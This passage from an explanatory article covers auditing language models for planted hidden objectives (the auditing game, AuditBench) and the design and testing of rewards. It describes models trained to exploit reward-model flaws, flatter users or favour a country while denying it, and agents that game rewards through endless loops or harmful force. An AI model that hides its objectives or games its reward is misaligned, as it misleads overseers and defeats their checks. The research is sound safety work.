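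The successful teams combined several methods. They searched the training data for suspicious themes and found the documents about reward models. They also used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. An investigator can label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. When the model added chocolate to a recipe where it didn't belong, some of the active features also responded to descriptions of flaws in reward models, which pointed to a reason for the odd habit.

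Other methods relied on prompts alone. The model had learned not to reveal its objective when writing as the assistant, but it sometimes described the flaws when investigators had it write the user's side of a conversation.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but with so few teams the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. Only one team lacked access to the weights and data, so its failure could also reflect its methods or bad luck. The task was made easier by the training data, which contained descriptions of the flaws the model exploited. And because all four teams studied the same model, the exercise doesn't show how often a team would report a hidden objective in a model that has none.

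False alarms could be a serious problem if hidden objectives are rare. Suppose one model in a hundred has a hidden objective, and an audit detects it three times out of four but raises a false alarm for one clean model in ten. Out of 10,000 models, the audit would correctly flag 75 and falsely flag 990, so only about 7% of the flagged models would have a hidden objective.

Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*. It consists of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent carries out the audits, so researchers can repeat them with different tools and compare how often the agent finds the behaviour.

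The agent did best with tools that used other language models to generate many varied prompts for the suspect model. Tools that examine activations helped in some cases but were less useful overall. Several tools produced good evidence when tested alone but did not make the agent's audits more successful, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Saliency maps had a similar weakness when people used them.

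These results seem to contradict the earlier exercise, where the team that could only prompt the model failed. But the two are hard to compare because the planted behaviours were different, and one used human investigators who could search training data while the other used copies of an AI agent.

### Do planted objectives resemble natural ones?

An audit method that finds planted objectives is useful only if it also finds those that ordinary training produces. *AuditBench* gives some reason to doubt that success on the first carries over to the second, because how easily the agent found a behaviour depended partly on how the researchers had planted it. Models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. Training models more thoroughly to deny the behaviour also made the audits harder.

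Short, specialised training also leaves unusually clear traces in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared models' activations before and after such training, and found that the differences revealed the subject of the training even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed this trace. An objective that develops slowly during months of varied training might leave no such trace.

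Planted objectives are also better defined than the ones in the other cases. Marks and colleagues knew theirs was there and could state it in one sentence. The purpose METR inferred depended on a false belief about the scorer, differed between agents and developed over several days of messages. In Island Navigation, the apparent goal of drowning came from a misread symbol and a penalty for each step, and no document in the training data described it.

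With planted objectives, researchers testing an audit method can at least tell when an answer is wrong. They could keep this advantage in a more realistic test by training agents on a reward with a known flaw and letting them find the exploit themselves, as Çağatan and Zhao, and Wu and Tang, did. The researchers would know what the reward favoured, and the auditors would have no documents to find. But the answer key would contain only the written objective, so the researchers would still have to establish by experiment which objective the trained agent pursued.

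## Revising the reward and testing the revision

Once testers have traced unwanted behaviour to the reward, the designers have to change the reward, and the change may introduce a new fault. Most designers propose a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, revise the reward and repeat. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year, and 22 had refined it by trial and error. Eighteen judged the reward by watching the trained agent, while only two scored example runs. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent's performance had levelled off, and seven because the agent had found a loophole.

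### How a reward becomes fitted to one learner

A revision that raises the score may help only with the algorithm, settings and length of training that the designers used. Suppose the race car's designers train for an hour. The car finishes 60% of runs with the checkpoint reward and 10% without it, so they keep the reward. After ten hours, the car trained with the reward would have learned the endless loop, while the car trained without it would finish nearly every time.

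Booth and colleagues call this overfitting the reward. They measured it in Hungry-Thirsty, the grid world where an agent can't eat while thirsty. Food and water are in different corners, each run lasts 200 steps, and after drinking, the agent has a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again. The task's score, separate from the reward, is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. Each reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

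The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards, varying either the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each update moves an estimate). They ranked the rewards by how much time the agents spent fed during training, and compared the rankings from different settings. The rank correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. In a similar comparison of 107 rewards across four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

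Chance probably explains some of the disagreement, because each score was an average over only ten agents. One reward scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. When the researchers repeated the test with 30 agents each, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was still large, but about half the original. Designers who pick the most extreme result from a large search can expect it to shrink in the same way when they retest it.

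The reward that ranked first at a discount of 0.99 gives 0.5 on each step when the agent isn't hungry and −0.05 on every other step. This is the task's own measure, rescaled and shifted. Rescaling and shifting leave the best policy unchanged because all runs are equally long. Over 1,000 new training runs at each discount, this reward did about as well at 0.5 as the reward that had ranked first there, and better at 0.8. But a different reward beat it when the learning rate was higher.

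Booth and colleagues recommend that designers define the reward twice, once as a fixed statement of the task and once as a training setting they can tune. Designers can then change the training version as often as they like and still compare agents by the fixed one. The experiments did not vary the length of training, so they don't show how common the race car's problem is.

### Thirty practitioners write a reward

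Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to train the best Hungry-Thirsty agent they could. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Their screen showed a map of where the agent spent its time, along with plots of the return and of the task's own measure. Any of the algorithms could learn from that measure alone, yet 97% of participants shaped the reward. On average, they tried 4.1 different rewards.

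The researchers then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as the best policy for the plain measure did. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of participants had written a reward that did not encode the task. The program chose new corners at random each time a participant trained an agent, so someone who trained only three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing the harder layout.

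The researchers checked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layout. They retrained agents on all of these participants' rewards with three standard algorithms, and counted a participant as overfitting if, with any of the three, a reward they had rejected clearly beat the one they submitted. By this measure, 15 of the 22 (68%) overfit. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

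This test finds overfitting easily, because a rejected reward only has to beat the chosen one with any one of the three algorithms. When the researchers compared averages over the three algorithms instead, the figure was 46% (11 of 24). The retests did not use the settings that participants had submitted, so neither figure shows that participants chose badly for their own set-up.

### Judging each situation by itself

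Booth and colleagues trace most of the invalid rewards to the habit of ranking the four situations from worst to best and choosing numbers to match, which 83% of participants did. But an agent maximises its total reward, so the time it spends in each situation matters too. Only 30% of participants mentioned this.

One participant's reward gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 when it was neither. This reward has a problem, even though the order of its values looks sensible. Suppose that thirst always returns ten steps after a drink and that there is no discounting. The agent can either drink, walk to the food, eat until it is thirsty and walk back, or stay at the water and keep drinking.

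| Distance to food | Steps in a round trip | Reward for the trip | Reward for staying at the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 14 | 8.85 | 7 |
| 9 steps | 20 | 5.55 | 10 |

When the food is nine steps away, the agent earns more by staying at the water and going hungry. Booth and colleagues found the same pattern in the real task, where this reward was valid when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but not when they were in opposite ones. In the simplified version, lowering the reward for being only hungry from 0.5 to 0 fixes the problem, because the long trip then earns 0.55 and staying earns nothing. The participant said during the session that a positive reward for being only hungry would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted one.

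### Letting language models revise the reward

Language models can now do much of this work. In the 2024 system Eureka, a language model reads a task description and the simulator's code, then writes several rewards as short programs. Eureka trains a policy on each and keeps the reward whose policy gets the best task score. It tells the model how the value of each part of that reward changed during training, and the model writes the next batch. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round for a simulated robot arm that has to press a button. The eight rewards in that round produced policies with success rates from 0% to 89%.

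Later systems change parts of this loop. Before training, CARD checks whether a new reward ranks stored successful runs above failed ones, which automates the check on preference order. REvolve keeps several groups of promising rewards instead of only the best one. RDA replaces the task score with a vision-language model's judgment of frames from a video of the agent.

*A Bird's-Eye View* introduces a benchmark called BIRD, which runs 14 such methods in a common framework. The researchers compared six of them on up to 21 robot-control tasks. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the other methods' results were hard to tell apart. Only four of the 30 design choices the researchers tested clearly helped.

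The searches found better policies without bringing the rewards closer to the ones supplied with the tasks. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, the average EPIC distance between the searched and supplied rewards rose slightly over five rounds, and a smaller distance did not predict a better score. The searches used only one learning algorithm for each group of tasks, so the results don't show whether the best rewards would work with another.

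People who automate reward design still have to specify the score used to choose between rewards, and the search for a reward can exploit faults in that score.

### High scores and strange movements

To check the scores, two of the paper's authors watched 257 clips of trained agents. They rated how fully each agent completed its task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked. On Meta-World, the correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark's scores was 0.78. It was only 0.36 on Assistax, where a robot helps a patient, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench, where a humanoid robot has to walk or crawl.

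Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much, so the fault lies in the reward and not only in the policies the learner happened to find. But 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench were the lowest possible, so low-scoring policies looked unnatural too. The nine cases therefore show that a high score is no evidence of normal walking, but not that pursuing a high score made the movement worse.

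On Assistax, one policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though at one point it pressed on the simulated arm with over 3 kN of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg. Contact force is hard to judge from a video. A separate Assistax measure, meant to reflect patients' preferences, gave this policy a low score.

Only two people rated the clips, and both were authors, so the ratings may not represent other people's views. The raters didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. They also agreed less on naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than on completion (0.83). The force on the patient's arm is firmer evidence because it comes from the simulator.

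The vision-language model used as a judge was least reliable on the best policies. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings of high-scoring policies differed from the benchmark's scores by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for the human raters. Some of this difference may come from errors in the benchmark's scores. Still, a search that relies on such a judge may not reliably distinguish good policies from better ones.

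### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers can't test a reward in every situation, so an agent may need to act sensibly where the reward is wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the agent treat the written reward as evidence about what the designers want. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind:

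P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true return),

where the average is over the behaviour that the written reward produces in that environment, and a higher β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the original environment are about equally probable, even if they differ elsewhere.

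In their example, a designer has tested a robot on dirt and grass, and the robot then encounters lava. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the total reward, and the true reward for crossing a lava square could be 20, 0 or −20, with equal probability. The direct route takes four steps and crosses one lava square, while the detour takes eight steps and avoids the lava.

| True reward for lava | Return from direct route | Return from detour |
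|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| −20 | −24 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |

A robot that maximises its average return over the plausible rewards still crosses the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it plan for the worst of them, which here means taking the detour. In their simulations, this robot avoided lava much better than one that took the written reward literally. It did less well when it relied on a classifier that could label terrain only as dirt, grass or target.

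The same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar square that contained a pot of gold. The method also assumes that the designers' reward works where they tested it and that their mistakes are random. The Hungry-Thirsty study partly supports the first assumption, since 25 of 30 rewards worked in the easier layout and 11 of those failed in the harder one. But many participants made the same mistake, so the mistakes were not random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work.

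### Searching for situations that expose a fault

An agent that acts cautiously still has a faulty reward. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) use the same kind of inference during development to help designers find the fault. Their program assigns a probability to each of a set of possible true rewards. It then proposes the environment where the designer's response should most reduce uncertainty about the true reward. The designer looks at the behavior the current reward produces there and revises the reward. The program then updates the probabilities and proposes another environment.

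In the lava example, another map of dirt and grass wouldn't help distinguish the three possible rewards, because the best route is the same under all of them. A map with lava on the direct route distinguishes a reward of −20 from the other two. A map where reaching the lava takes a few extra steps distinguishes 20 from 0. Unlike the search for high-regret levels by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, this method doesn't rely on the written reward being correct in the situations it finds.

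He and Dragan tested the method on a simplified driving task, in which a car must change lanes among other cars and obstacles. The car's behaviour in environments kept aside for testing improved more quickly with their program's help. The program needs a simulator or learned model that covers the situations the car will face, and a designer who can recognise bad behaviour when the program presents it.

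### A procedure for retesting

Designers can combine these lessons into a routine for each revision. They could apply it to the race car, whose checkpoint reward makes it loop forever at a discount of 0.99.

1. Change one thing. Suppose the designers make the checkpoint pay only once per run. They leave the finish reward, the discount, the stopping rule and the algorithm's settings alone, and add a flag to the state that shows whether the car has collected the checkpoint.
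2. Predict the effect before training. One lap followed by the finish would return 0.97 + 10 × 0.99¹³ ≈ 9.7, while driving straight there returns 9.1. The car would therefore finish, but only after an unnecessary lap. The designers can reject this revision on paper, delete the checkpoint reward instead and predict a finish in ten steps. The sanity checks and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient can reveal other problems at this stage.
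3. Retrain on both the old and the new reward, with several random seeds and a second algorithm. Five seeds, two rewards and two algorithms take 20 training runs, half as many as most of the searches in BIRD. MDPvis or a similar tool can then show where the two sets of rollouts differ.
4. Test the agents on situations and measures that played no part in choosing the revision. For the car, these could include new tracks, the number of steps to the finish and the force of any collisions.
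5. Record the change, the prediction and all the results, including failures.

Comparisons based on few seeds can easily be misleading. Suppose five of ten agents trained on the old reward learn to finish, and eight of ten trained on the new one do. If the two rewards were equally good, the new one would do at least this much better about one time in six. Designers who have tried many revisions should also test the best one on new seeds, because it may have scored best partly by luck.

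If the new reward helps only one of the two algorithms, it may be fitted to that algorithm, or the other may be too weak to learn from it. Comparing the two agents' returns under the new reward, as with the soccer agent's vibrating and scoring runs, can show whether the second algorithm has missed a better policy. If it has, changing the reward again may not be the right fix.

A held-back test also loses its value once designers use it to choose another revision. If the car fails on a new track and they adjust the reward until it succeeds, they need different tracks for the next test.

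*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes a written record that designers keep up to date throughout a system's use. They use it to list the measures they considered, explain why they chose the states, actions and rewards, and specify in advance what should prompt an update. For the race car, that could be a new track layout or a different learning algorithm, since either could make an old test result unreliable.
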